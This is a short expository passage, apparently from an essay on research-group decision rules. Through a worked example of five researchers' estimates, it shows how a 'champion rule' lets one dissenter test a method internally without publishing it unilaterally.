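Now suppose the estimates are −2.1, −1.4, −0.9, −0.6 and +0.3. The majority keeps the draft private, but the fifth researcher still thinks the method is worth pursuing. To decide what gets tested, the group could adopt a champion rule that gives each member one vote a year. A member can use it to secure three months of the group's computing time for a project that passes a safety check and stays inside the laboratory, even if everyone else thinks the project is a waste.

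She can use her vote to test the method, but not to post the draft. With an estimate of only +0.3, she might prefer to save the vote for a more promising idea. If she runs the tests, she can show her colleagues the results and ask them to vote again on publication.
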